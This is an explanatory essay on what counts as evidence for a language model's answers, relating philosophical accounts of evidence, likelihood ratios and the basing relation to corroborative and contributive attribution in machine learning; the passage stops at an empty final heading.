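# What counts as evidence for a language model's outputs

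## Evidence, reasons and causes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When someone asks it a question, its answer may draw on statements in the question, documents fetched by a search step, the very large body of text it learned from, and the reasoning it wrote before reaching its conclusion. Anyone who relies on the answer needs to know whether a source gives good reason to accept it, and whether that source helped produce it. These are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because a source often does both. A model can cite a document that proves its claim even though the document had no effect on the claim. A passage that proves nothing can also make a model more likely to choose a particular word.

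Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long dealt with a version of this problem in people, who do not always hold a belief for the best reasons they have. Machine-learning researchers came to it through engineering and study it under the name "attribution". The two fields use different terms, and philosophers draw some distinctions that are finer than anything engineers currently measure.

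### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in the training text. The weights stay fixed after training, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, and a user's question does not change them. Training text can therefore affect an answer only through how it changed the weights. What a model can state from its weights, without relying on information in the prompt, is called parametric memory.

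The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. In many products, a search step first adds retrieved documents to the user's question, and the model receives both as one long sequence of tokens. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) give the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should predict "Berlin". The system selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and appends it to the sequence. The same step then runs again on the longer sequence, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

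Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write this down compactly. Let C be the context (the documents), Q the question and R the response, made up of tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(R | C, Q) = P(r₁ | C, Q) × P(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × P(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

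Under the formula, the model's own words become input. If it writes out some reasoning before its answer, that reasoning joins the documents in the sequence and can shift the answer in the same way. The formula has no step in which the model looks something up in a document and records that it did so. A document affects the answer only by changing the probabilities of tokens. The model generates citations by the same procedure, so a citation may name the document that shifted the probabilities, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

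### What makes something evidence

People use the word "evidence" for very different things. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) opens with the contrast between the detective, for whom evidence is the sort of thing that goes into a plastic bag, and philosophers who have variously identified it with sense data, with current mental states, or with everything a person knows. Underneath these lies an idea that does not depend on choosing among them: evidence for a conclusion makes the conclusion more likely to be true. In symbols, with E for the evidence and H for the hypothesis:

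E is evidence for H if and only if P(H | E) > P(H).

The suspect's blood on the knife is evidence that he committed the murder if his guilt is more probable given the blood than without it. This definition doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Koplik spots, small marks inside the mouth, were a sign of measles before any doctor had noticed the connection. The encyclopedia calls this indicator evidence and distinguishes it from normative evidence, which gives a particular person reason to believe something. Someone who has never heard of Koplik spots would be unreasonable to diagnose measles on seeing them, even though the spots are indicator evidence of it. From here on, "evidence" alone means indicator evidence, so something can be evidence even if no person or model uses it.

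Evidence can also raise a probability without making it high. The entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a positive test for a rare disease. To use invented numbers, suppose one person in a thousand has the disease, and the test comes back positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who do not. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. The result is quite strong evidence of the disease, but the patient very probably does not have it.

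To say how strong, one can use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

For the test, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. E supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and has no bearing on it if the ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it, so 1 to 999 becomes 18 to 999.

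Other measures give different results. One subtracts the old probability from the new, and another divides the new by the old. For the rare disease, these give a gain of 1.7 percentage points and a factor of nearly 18. If half of the people tested have the disease, the same positive result raises the probability from 50 to about 95 per cent, so the difference rises to 45 points while the factor drops to 1.9. The likelihood ratio is 18 in both populations. It separates what the test contributes from what one believed beforehand, which makes it convenient for comparing sources. Whether it is the uniquely correct measure is unsettled. Glass and McCartney, in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, repaired an earlier argument for it by replacing one premise with a more plausible one, and Roche replied to them in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood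 ratio measure*. The choice of measure matters little for the purposes below, because all three count the same things as evidence.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein raises a more troublesome objection. Learning that Mark Spitz, the Olympic swimming champion, has gone for a swim raises the probability that he has just drowned, since people on dry land seldom drown, but hardly anyone would call it evidence that he has drowned. One response is to keep the definition and treat the case like the rare disease. The swim multiplies the odds of drowning several times over, but those odds were so small that Spitz is still almost certainly alive. This response requires a second, more demanding notion for everyday purposes, and "support" can serve. A source supports a statement when the source, taken as true, gives good reason to accept the statement. Spitz's swim is then evidence that he has drowned,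 but does not support that conclusion, because it is still far too improbable to accept.

Likelihood ratios also show why anyone checking an answer should care what caused it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who suggests an answer while asking a question. If the model would have given that answer anyway, its agreement independently corroborates the user; if it agrees only because of the suggestion, its agreement adds no evidence. If a model repeats whatever the user suggests, the probability that it agrees is 1 whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a model is unaffected by suggestions, and gives this answer 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong, its agreement has a ratio of 8, even though its output is the same as the first model's.

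### Having a reason and believing for it

Philosophers draw the same distinction for people. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes two jurors who hear substantial evidence that a defendant is innocent. One believes the defendant is innocent because of that evidence. The other remains undecided, then comes to believe the same thing because his horoscope advises him to see the best in people that day. Both beliefs are true, and both jurors have propositional justification (they are aware of facts that justify the belief), but only the first has doxastic justification (his belief rests on those facts).

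The second juror's belief lacks the basing relation to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this relation as holding between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. If the horoscope had advised suspicion, the second juror would presumably have voted to convict on the same evidence, so his being right this time is little reason to expect him to be right at the next trial.

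Most philosophers hold that a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains the belief. The standard objection is that one belief can cause another in the wrong way, without being a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. The belief rattles him, so he drops his tea, which scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it is no part of his reason for holding it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and every causal theory needs some way to exclude such chains.

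Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. This handles the tea case, but it also implies that if Sally infers one thing from her premises and then a further thing from the first, her final belief does not rest on the original premises. Most people would say it does. Moore instead favours requiring that the reason cause the belief in virtue of being a good reason for it. Seeing Sylvia fails this test because it led to the belief about the leg by being startling and had no logical bearing on leg pain. Moore's version requires more than a causal link, and it raises the most difficulty when the believer is replaced by a language model.

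Counterfactual theories loosen the requirement that a reason must cause the belief that rests on it. They grew out of Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer reads his tarot-style cards and becomes completely convinced that the client did not commit the eighth. He then finds a complicated but sound line of reasoning to the same conclusion. He sees that it is sound, but the crimes are so horrible, and he wants the culprit caught so badly, that only the cards can convince him. Lehrer's intuition is that the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, and it is easy to see why, since the lawyer is much like the second juror. Marshall Swain took the intuition seriously and proposed that a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it, provided the reason would have caused it if the actual causes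 had been absent and the person had still held the belief.

Joseph Tolliver replied with a counterexample. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time of one swing. She knows that either quantity can be calculated from the other. If she had not measured the length but still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have sustained her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that she based her belief about the length on the period, when in fact she based her belief about the period on the length.

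Tolliver's own theory is doxastic. It holds that a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that the reason is evidence for it, with a further condition to settle which belief rests on which in cases like the pendulum. But a person can think a reason supports a belief without holding the belief for that reason. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. One day the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel agrees. It would be very odd to conclude that his belief that it rained this morning now rests on his belief in God.

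Keith Korcz holds that a belief can be based on a reason through either a suitable cause or a suitably formed opinion about the reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. This account comes closest to an experiment we can run on a language model, which is to remove the source and check whether the model still gives the same answer. The doxastic account instead suggests asking the model for its reasons, though the example of Ezekiel suggests that its reply may be unreliable.

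*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation to language models and concludes that their outputs systematically lack it, because correct actions appear alongside faulty explanations and correct diagnoses fail to lead to working fixes. Those mismatches are good grounds for distrusting the explanations, but weaker grounds for saying that no answer is ever based on any source. The argument also leaves open whether a model can have evidence at all. "Use" is a more modest term, because a source is used if it helped to produce the output, whether or not the model has beliefs.

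### Two meanings of attribution

The distinction between support and use has caused confusion over terminology among engineers. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) observes that two research communities meant unrelated things by attributing an output to a source. Researchers in natural language processing meant finding a source that backs up the output, as a footnote does. Researchers working on explanations of model behaviour meant finding the training examples that influenced the output. The paper calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

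A corroborative test compares the content of a source with the content of a statement. The criterion can be identical wording, paraphrase, or textual entailment, which means roughly that the statement follows from the source. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it. The sources also need not come from the training data, and can even be written after the model finished training.

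Contributive attribution depends on the model, because it concerns what that model would have done if its developers had trained it without a given source. Most methods measure the change in loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Worledge and colleagues point out that loss does not measure meaning, and they propose comparing what the model would write with and without the source in its training data. Suppose a model answers that the moon's diameter is "3,475 kilometers", but would have answered "3,475,000 meters" if a certain document had been left out of its training. Both answers make the same claim, so on this test the document did not contribute. If the model would instead have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document would count as contributing, because that answer lacks the precise figure.

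The original definition restricted contributive attribution to training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to the prompt, where checking the counterfactual takes far less computation because one can delete a passage and run the model again without retraining it. They also give a clear example of how contributive and corroborative attribution can differ. If a model misreads a fact in a document and writes something false, a corroborative method may find nothing to cite, because no passage supports the false statement. A contributive method should still identify the passage that the model misread.

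Corroborative attribution names sources that support an output, and contributive attribution names sources the model used to produce it. These correspond well to the philosophers' notions of support and basis, but neither match is exact. Entailment is stricter than support. The fact that the German parliament sits in Berlin is a good reason to think Berlin is the capital, but it doesn't entail it, since the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague while the capital is Amsterdam. Support is also judged on the assumption that the source is true, so a well-corroborated statement can be false if its source is false. And a contributing source need not be a basis in the philosophers' sense, because a cause of a belief need not be its basis, as Plantinga's teacup example shows.

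Some tasks need both kinds of attribution, because neither can replace the other. Worledge and colleagues imagine a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. She needs contributive attribution to check that the draft has not borrowed clauses from contracts written for another state, and corroborative attribution to check that it complies with local law.

### One answer, two documents

For example, a user asks a model what the capital of Germany is, and a search step places two documents in the prompt. One is an encyclopedia entry containing the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany". The other is a travel article that praises Berlin's nightlife at length but doesn't mention the government or use the word "capital". The model answers "Berlin".

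We can tell whether a document supports the answer just by reading it. The encyclopedia entry does, and the travel article does not. The article may still be very faint evidence, since travel writers probably cover capitals more than other cities, which would put its likelihood ratio slightly above 1. A ratio that close to 1 barely changes the probability that the answer is correct, so the article gives too little reason to accept it.

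Use depends on the model, and reading will not reveal it. With the same documents and the same answer, four situations are possible:

| | The model used the document | The model did not use the document |
|---|---|---|
| **The encyclopedia entry (supports "Berlin")** | The weights do not reliably yield the capital, and the sentence in the entry produces the answer. | The answer comes from parametric memory, and the entry makes no difference. |
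| **The nightlife article (does not support "Berlin")** | The repeated word "Berlin" raises the probability of that token enough to produce the answer. | The answer comes from memory or from the entry, and the article makes no difference. |

A citation to the encyclopedia entry looks equally good in both cells of its row. For a fact this familiar, the right-hand cell is much more likely with any current model; the left-hand cell is more plausible for something that happened last week. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) explain in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage can state exactly what the reader needs to check an answer and still score near zero on a method that measures the effect of removing it, because the model can supply the same fact from its weights. Their example is a programming manual that correctly says a command works in one version of a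 software library. A system that discards low-scoring passages would discard the manual, although it is the reader's best means of verifying the answer. The score alone does not distinguish the manual from the nightlife article in the right-hand column.

In the lower left cell, the answer is correct but its cause is not a reason for it. A reader can't detect this by checking "Berlin" against an atlas, but the same cause can produce a wrong answer to another question. A model that picks whichever city appears most often in its documents would answer "Istanbul" when asked for the capital of Turkey after a travel article about Istanbul. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' misread passage belongs in the same cell, as does a user's unsupported suggestion that a model repeats.

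The natural way to test whether a document contributed to a model's answer is to delete it and rerun the model. But if the model's memory and an encyclopedia entry would each have been enough to produce the answer (overdetermination), removing the entry won't change the answer, even if the entry influenced the model's internal computation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their removal test measures dependence, not internal reliance.

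Even the upper left cell falls short of what Moore would ask for. Suppose that removing the encyclopedia entry changes the answer, so that the entry both supports the answer and produced it. The entry may still have worked as the nightlife article does, by containing the word "Berlin", regardless of what it states about the capital. One could test this by replacing the entry with a text that uses nearly the same words but asserts something else, for instance that Bonn is the capital of Germany and Berlin is not. If the model still answers "Berlin", the original statement about the capital did not produce the answer. This inference holds only if the model cannot produce the answer from its weights, since a model with a firm memory of German geography would also answer "Berlin", by correctly rejecting the altered text.

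## Which inputs can be evidence for a language model

An input is evidence for a language model's answer if it was more likely to appear when the answer is right than when it is wrong, which means its likelihood ratio is above 1. Checking this requires looking outside the model at how the input came to be there, because the way the model computes token probabilities does not distinguish evidence from other inputs that affect the answer. An input that was equally likely to appear either way can still cause the answer to change, but it is not evidence for it.

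It is harder to say whether the model *has* that evidence, in the way a doctor who knows about Koplik spots has evidence of measles. Philosophers disagree, and some think a model cannot have evidence for anything.

### Inputs in the prompt

Suppose a user tells a model that her car is blue, and when she later asks what colour her car is, the model answers "blue". *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), which defends the view that systems such as ChatGPT understand, believe and know things, treats this as the easy case, in which the model's evidence is the user's testimony. Her statement is good evidence because people are rarely wrong about the colour of their own cars and seldom have a motive to lie about it. If she also says that the answer to her physics homework is probably 12, the remark may sway the model just as much, but it is weak evidence because students often get physics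 homework wrong.

Cappelen and Dever also use a user's statements to answer the philosopher Murray Shanahan, who holds that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them in light of evidence from the world. In their example, a user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that he has drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT puts the probability of red at 99.9 per cent. When he adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT lowers the probability to zero. This is correct because no red marble in the bag is small, so the likelihood ratio for red is 0, which makes the odds of red 0 too. Cappelen and Dever add that many people update badly and still have beliefs. But one exchange is weak support for a general ability, especially when the puzzle is of a kind common in textbooks. The user may also have made up the bag. In that case his statements still support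 the answer to the puzzle, because support is judged by taking the source as true, but they are not evidence about any real marble.

A retrieved document is usually testimony too, from an author the user has never met. Its value as evidence depends on both the author and the search that found it. A search for "proof that Bonn is the capital of Germany" will probably return a page containing that claim whether or not it is true, so the page's presence in the prompt is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Five pages copied from one press release are little better than one, because any error in the release will be in all five.

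Tool results, unlike testimony, are evidence in the way a thermometer reading is. When a calculator returns 125 for 58 + 67, the result is evidence because a working calculator would have returned a different number if the sum were different. But it is evidence only about the sum the model entered. If the model misread the problem and should have entered 58 + 76, the result doesn't support its answer, even though the calculator worked correctly.

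An instruction usually has no bearing on whether the answer is true. "Reply in French" can change every token of a reply that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it isn't evidence that Berlin is the capital. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it cannot support a statement in the sense used here. It gives a reason to do something. If a shop instructs its assistant to recommend the shop's own kettle, the assistant has a reason to recommend it, but the instruction isn't evidence that the kettle is any good. Instructions can still provide evidence incidentally. "Book a table for the four of us" is good evidence that there are four people, and when the question is what the user wants, her instructions may be the best evidence available.

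Cues such as the order of options in a multiple-choice test are usually only causes of a model's answer, not evidence for it. If the examiner shuffles the options, position has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a model that favours the third option is biased. But suppose the examiner of a chemistry test unknowingly puts the correct option third in 40 per cent of questions with four options. Any given wrong option then comes third 20 per cent of the time, so being third has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises an option's probability of being correct from 25 to 40 per cent. Position in this test is evidence about chemistry, though only because of the examiner's habits, and the prompt looks the same as it would if the options had been shuffled.

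Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, favour accounts on which evidence is always of something, for something and to someone with the background knowledge to use it. The examiner's habit shows why background knowledge matters. An option's position is indicator evidence even if nobody has noticed the habit, but it gives a reason to choose the third option only to someone who has. A model trained on text that included the examiner's old papers might favour third options because of the habit, while another might favour them for reasons unrelated to exams, and a single answer wouldn't be enough to tell which model was which.

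The model's own written reasoning is a more unusual input because the model both writes and reads it. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a race between four people in which exactly two of them tie. Claude, Anthropic's model, can write that there are 6 ways to choose the pair who tie and 6 ways to order the pair and the two other runners, and conclude that 36 outcomes are possible. These steps add no information about the race beyond what is in the question, but they are useful because a limited reasoner may not see what the premises imply until it has written the steps out. How much they raise the probability that 36 is right depends on how reliably the model writes correct steps.

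A sentence that only states the conclusion in advance is much weaker evidence for it. If a model writes "the capital is clearly Bonn" and then answers "Bonn", the sentence may well have caused the answer. But both probably came from the same faulty memory, so the sentence can't be used to check the answer.

### Being told and being trained

ChatGPT can name Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia without the user having told it. Cappelen and Dever respond to a sceptical argument that it has no evidence for this answer. The argument is that a language model has no senses, so it cannot gain evidence, and that without evidence it has no justification and therefore no knowledge.

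Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that the sentence "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia" in the training text told the model this fact, much as the user told it the colour of her car. They point out that the model did not understand English at the time of training, and a text cannot tell you anything if you do not understand it. The model also knows many things that the training text never stated, and rejects many that it did.

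Their point about understanding is strongest at the start of training. But they also say that the trained model understands English, so it must have begun to at some stage, presumably gradually. After that stage, it could have learned things from documents in the ordinary way, by understanding them. Understanding can also come after memorisation. A child who memorises a Latin prayer and learns Latin years later can then find out what she has been reciting.

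Cappelen and Dever's argument works against the crude view that a language model believes exactly what its training text asserted. It works much less well against the view that the model forms its opinions from a mass of conflicting testimony, with some inference added. The model knows things nobody stated, but this shows only that testimony is not its sole source. Someone who is told the populations of two cities can work out which is larger. The model also rejects some statements in its training text, but people reject testimony every day, often because of other testimony.

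Training text also differs from ordinary testimony in a way that may matter more, which is that the model generally has no record of where a particular fact came from. A retrieved document is in the prompt when the model answers, often with its author and date, whereas a training document has only changed the weights, and those changes are mixed with the changes from everything else. Researchers can estimate how much a training document influenced an answer, but the model does not use such estimates when it answers. This makes it hard for the model to take the source into account, as a careful listener would. People often have the same difficulty. Most people who can name the capital of Mongolia couldn't say where they learned it, but it would be harsh to conclude that they don't know it.

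Cappelen and Dever still give the training text a role. They argue that it puts the model in contact with the world, because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world and indirect contact is still contact. One might object that a model that has only testimony cannot check it, whereas a person who doubts what she has heard can go and look. They reply that further testimony can relieve doubts about earlier testimony, and that someone who doubts all testimony at once is no worse off than someone who doubts all of her senses at once. The objection is also somewhat weaker now that models can run a calculation or a program and read the result.

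### Whether an inclination can be evidence

Instead of the testimonial view, Cappelen and Dever offer "Saying-to-Believing", which they call a toy model of how a language model forms beliefs. On this account, ChatGPT believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia because training has inclined it to write so. When a person finds something plausible to say, this normally reflects a belief she already had, but they suggest that a language model's inclination need not reflect any earlier belief. They then make the bolder claim that the inclination is also the model's evidence.

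Cappelen and Dever suggest, by analogy with human speakers, that a language model's inclinations can be evidence. English speakers immediately feel that "Hold the newsreader's nose squarely, waiter, or friendly milk will countermand my trousers" is grammatical and that "Uranium slither quickly and under proper sufficiency or." is not. They use this feeling as evidence, and any theory they give of the difference comes afterwards. The feeling comes from long exposure to English, working on an inherited mental structure that is well suited to learn from it. A model's inclinations also come from long exposure to language, working on a structure suited to learn from it.

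They mean the question seriously, because the two kinds of training differ, as do the structures that undergo them, and these differences may matter. Perhaps the inclinations are evidence for the model only in an extended sense of the word. Their boldest suggestion is that the inclination is a form of perception, and that the model does look to see what the capital of Mongolia is, using a faculty that people lack.

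The analogy is weakest where it has to connect the inclination with the facts. What counts as grammatical English depends on how English speakers speak and judge, so exposure to English trains the feeling on the very thing the feeling is about. The capital of Mongolia does not depend on what people write. An inclination to continue text is primarily evidence about text, and it is evidence about Mongolia only to the extent that people write about Mongolia accurately. They mostly do, but where most writers make the same mistake, exposure to their writing will produce an equally strong inclination to repeat it.

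Suppose (the figures are invented) that on questions about capitals, a model strongly favours a city 95 per cent of the time when it is the right answer and 1 per cent of the time when it is a wrong one. The strong inclination then has a likelihood ratio of 95. Suppose also that on questions where there is a popular myth, the model strongly favours the truth 30 per cent of the time and the myth 60 per cent of the time. If you know only that one of two answers is true and the other is the myth, a strong inclination towards one of them has a ratio of 0.5, so it counts against that answer. Whether a model's inclinations are evidence for its answers therefore depends on the subject, and one can measure it.

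The ratios are also the same whoever uses them. A linguist who speaks no Hungarian can use a Hungarian speaker's reactions as evidence about Hungarian grammar, and a researcher who can read a model's token probabilities can use them as evidence about Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever say that on their view some things are evidence for the model but not for us. If they mean that a person's own urge to finish a sentence is a poor guide to the facts, they are right. But if the model's position is special, it is because of how the model accesses the evidence.

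I expect a linguist would object most strongly to the comparison with grammar, because speakers can feel that a sentence is ungrammatical and still judge that it is grammatical. "The horse raced past the barn fell" strikes most people as ungrammatical until someone compares it with "The horse driven past the barn fell". The feeling can be evidence for the judgement because the two are distinct. If believing something amounts to little more than being inclined to write it, and the inclination is also the evidence, then every belief comes with its own evidence, including a belief in a book that the model has just invented. Cappelen and Dever could answer that evidence is fallible, and that a mirage is evidence of water. That seems right, but their case then depends almost entirely on how reliable the inclination is, and the comparison with grammar adds very little. Their position would be stronger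 if models could weigh their inclinations, for instance by becoming less confident when they learn that their memory for a subject is poor.

They do think that a model's justification often goes beyond its inclinations. When they asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk rock, it answered yes and mentioned the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics about taboo subjects and the later groups it inspired. These facts support the claim. But the first word of the answer was "Yes", and a model writes its tokens in order, so the paragraphs that followed can't have produced that word. The same facts may have influenced the answer through the weights, but the written paragraphs don't establish that.

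### Belief, reasons and basing

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs for its evidence to support. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) deny this in *The Epistemological AI Turn*. They start from the traditional analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. They argue that models fail on all counts. Models have no beliefs, because believing something means being in a mental state of taking it to be true, and machines have no mental states. They also lack justification, which needs rational grounds, because a model's written reasoning only outlines how it formed an answer. And models do not seek the truth. In their view, crediting models with human-like knowledge is a category mistake, meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing.

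The truth condition is the easiest to address. The traditional analysis of knowledge requires the proposition to be true, and "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia" is true whoever writes it. The objection that models don't seek the truth may be fair, but it concerns justification.

The part about belief is harder to assess because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition. If only things with minds have beliefs, and machines have no minds, then machines have no beliefs, but whether machines have minds was the point at issue. Cappelen and Dever reason in the opposite direction. They argue that ChatGPT evidently answers questions, that answering questions takes understanding and belief, and that ChatGPT therefore has whatever belief requires. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that ChatGPT answers questions in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever do have a good reply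 to the common argument that a model merely predicts text. Predicting text doesn't rule out answering questions, just as being made of dyed linen and cotton doesn't stop a hundred-dollar bill from being worth a hundred dollars.

Other researchers have looked for definitions that are easier to apply. *Language Models with Rationality*, as Krzanowski and Lipińska describe it, counts a model as believing a proposition if it consistently affirms the proposition, its paraphrases and its implications. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge, one of which requires only a true belief, to language models. Krzanowski and Lipińska object that such proposals concern how a model functions and miss what the traditional analysis is about. But they concede that machines might have knowledge under reliabilism, on which a belief can count as knowledge if a dependable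 process produced it, and that future systems might meet even the traditional standard.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models have at most something like animal knowledge. The term comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who distinguishes animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable process, from reflective knowledge, which also needs a grasp of the reasons. For example, anyone can apply Pythagoras's theorem by trusting a textbook, but only someone who has followed a proof understands why it is true. On Hila's view, models reliably transmit what people have already established, but they have no access to the reasons that justify it and cannot evaluate evidence.

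Transmission fits an answer from parametric memory better than an answer from the prompt. The model may have no access to whatever once justified "Ulaanbaatar". In the marbles example, the reasons are in the prompt, and one can change them and check whether the answer changes to match. Transmission also cannot fully account for a model's correct proof of something nobody had proved before, since there was no earlier justification to pass on. The steps of a correct proof are the reasons for its conclusion, and the model wrote them out before anyone read them. This is an objection to Hila's view that a model's new findings count as knowledge only once people can explain them.

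Hila could still say that writing down reasons is not the same as grasping them, and that a model lacks the access to its own representations that grasping them would take. Most human beliefs also fall short of the reflective standard, as Hila accepts. Students inherit most of their knowledge from textbooks, and commuters cross bridges without checking the engineering. On Hila's account, these beliefs are still acceptable because somebody along the chain understood the reasons. Hila does not rule out in principle that a model could play that role, so much depends on what models can do when they check reasoning.

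*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* uses two engineering tasks to examine whether language models act on the reasons they give. In the first, a model recommended ways to make programs run faster. Only 41 per cent of its explanations matched the measurements, but the success rate of its recommendations was 31 percentage points higher. For one program it recommended vectorisation, which processes several numbers at once, on the grounds that this would reduce the time lost fetching data from memory. The program did speed up, but for a different reason. In the second task, adjusting the settings of a machine-learning system, 90 per cent of the explanations were right but only 60 per cent of the actions worked. The paper concludes that the model's actions do not come from its explanations.

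The recommendations may still have rested on something else. The paper proposes that the model succeeded at the speed-up task because training had given it rules of thumb that work. A recommendation based on a sound rule of thumb may rest on a good reason, even if the model wrote down a different one. The paper treats the model as the opposite of a craftsman who acts well from experience but cannot explain how. On this view, the craftsman's actions have a proper basis, while the model gives fluent explanations without one. But if rules of thumb learned in training produced the model's successes, the model is more like the craftsman than the paper allows.

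The settings task shows even less about basing. A model can base its remedy on a correct diagnosis and still get the remedy wrong. Testing whether it did so would require changing the diagnosis and seeing whether the remedy changed too. The paper also reports that the model did worse when it received more feedback, and takes this as a further sign that its outputs are not based on accumulated evidence. But if more feedback makes the output worse, then the output depends on the feedback, even though the model uses it badly.

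### Evidence for the user

Someone who denies that models have evidence can still accept that users get evidence from them. When a traveller who has never heard of Ulaanbaatar asks for the capital of Mongolia, the model's answer is good evidence for him even if the model believes nothing, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature although the thermometer has no beliefs. Conversely, when the owner of the blue car tells the model its color and the model repeats it to her, she learns nothing about her car, although the model had her testimony as evidence (if it can have evidence at all).

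Cappelen and Dever (2021) take the comparison with instruments further in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine an engineer called Alfred, who thinks that the outputs of AI programs have no content of their own. If a program gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550, Alfred thinks the number means nothing, and the bank should take notice of it only because it came from highly reliable software. When SkinVision, a program that assesses moles, prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", he thinks the programmer is speaking through it, much as an author speaks through a printed page.

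The philosopher in the dialogue asks Alfred to suppose that a perverse programmer made SkinVision print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead. If the programmer's wishes determine what the output means, the mole detector is now very bad legal software, which seems absurd. Alfred falls back on the claim that meaning doesn't matter as long as the program prompts doctors to operate at the right times, just as a hammer only has to drive in nails. The philosopher replies that people use SkinVision to find something out, so they need to know what its outputs indicate. Cappelen and Dever admit that they have not refuted Alfred.

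Their examples are scoring and detection programs, so Alfred's view needs some adjustment before it fits a language model. He can say that a model's sentences have their ordinary English meaning even if the model doesn't mean anything by them, as when a monkey at a keyboard types a line of Shakespeare by chance. But a thermometer measures one quantity, so one record of accuracy covers all its readings, whereas a language model may be excellent on capital cities and poor on the opening hours of a village museum. The user therefore has to understand the sentence to know which record applies, though she may be able to ignore the question of whether the model meant it.

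Khosrowi and Finn ask whether a generative system's output is evidence or only a hypothesis that still needs evidence. They imagine AlphaPot, modelled on a real system that reconstructs broken Iberian pottery in three dimensions. AlphaPot has learned from scans of many pots and has done well on tests where researchers knew the original shape. Archaeologists now give it a broken pot whose original shape nobody knows, and it produces a plausible reconstruction. If this output is only a hypothesis, they must find evidence that the pot really looked like that before they can use the reconstruction to argue about where the pot came from.

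One sceptical view in the philosophy of computer simulation is that a simulation's result is a prediction and not new evidence, because it follows from the simulation's assumptions and an ideal reasoner would already have seen that. The philosopher Wendy Parker replies that such a result can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for the claim exists. This can give new knowledge to people who lack that other evidence or don't understand how it bears on the claim. Khosrowi and Finn think AlphaPot's reconstruction is at least higher-order evidence. More tentatively, they suggest that it may be synthetic evidence, which would be new even to experts who had all the same scans but could not extract the pattern from them.

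The bolder suggestion depends partly on what a pattern is. If patterns exist in the material whether or not anyone finds them, AlphaPot has only brought out what was already in the scans, but it has added something if a pattern comes into existence when something represents it. This probably matters less to the archaeologist than AlphaPot's record on pots of known shape, which she can use to judge how far to trust the reconstruction. Khosrowi and Finn do not sharply distinguish hypotheses from evidence. A reconstruction with no evidence for it is a hypothesis, but one with enough evidence can support further claims, for example about trade between two settlements. They limit their argument to the historical sciences, though they expect the question to arise elsewhere.

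Parker's idea also applies to answers from parametric memory. The answer "Ulaanbaatar" is evidence that good sources name Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia, which is more useful to someone who hasn't read those sources than to someone who has. Similarly, a user who pastes a report into the prompt and asks for a summary may understand the report better afterwards, but the summary isn't independent evidence of the events the report describes. If she counts the report and the summary as two sources, she counts the same evidence twice.

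### What an experiment could change

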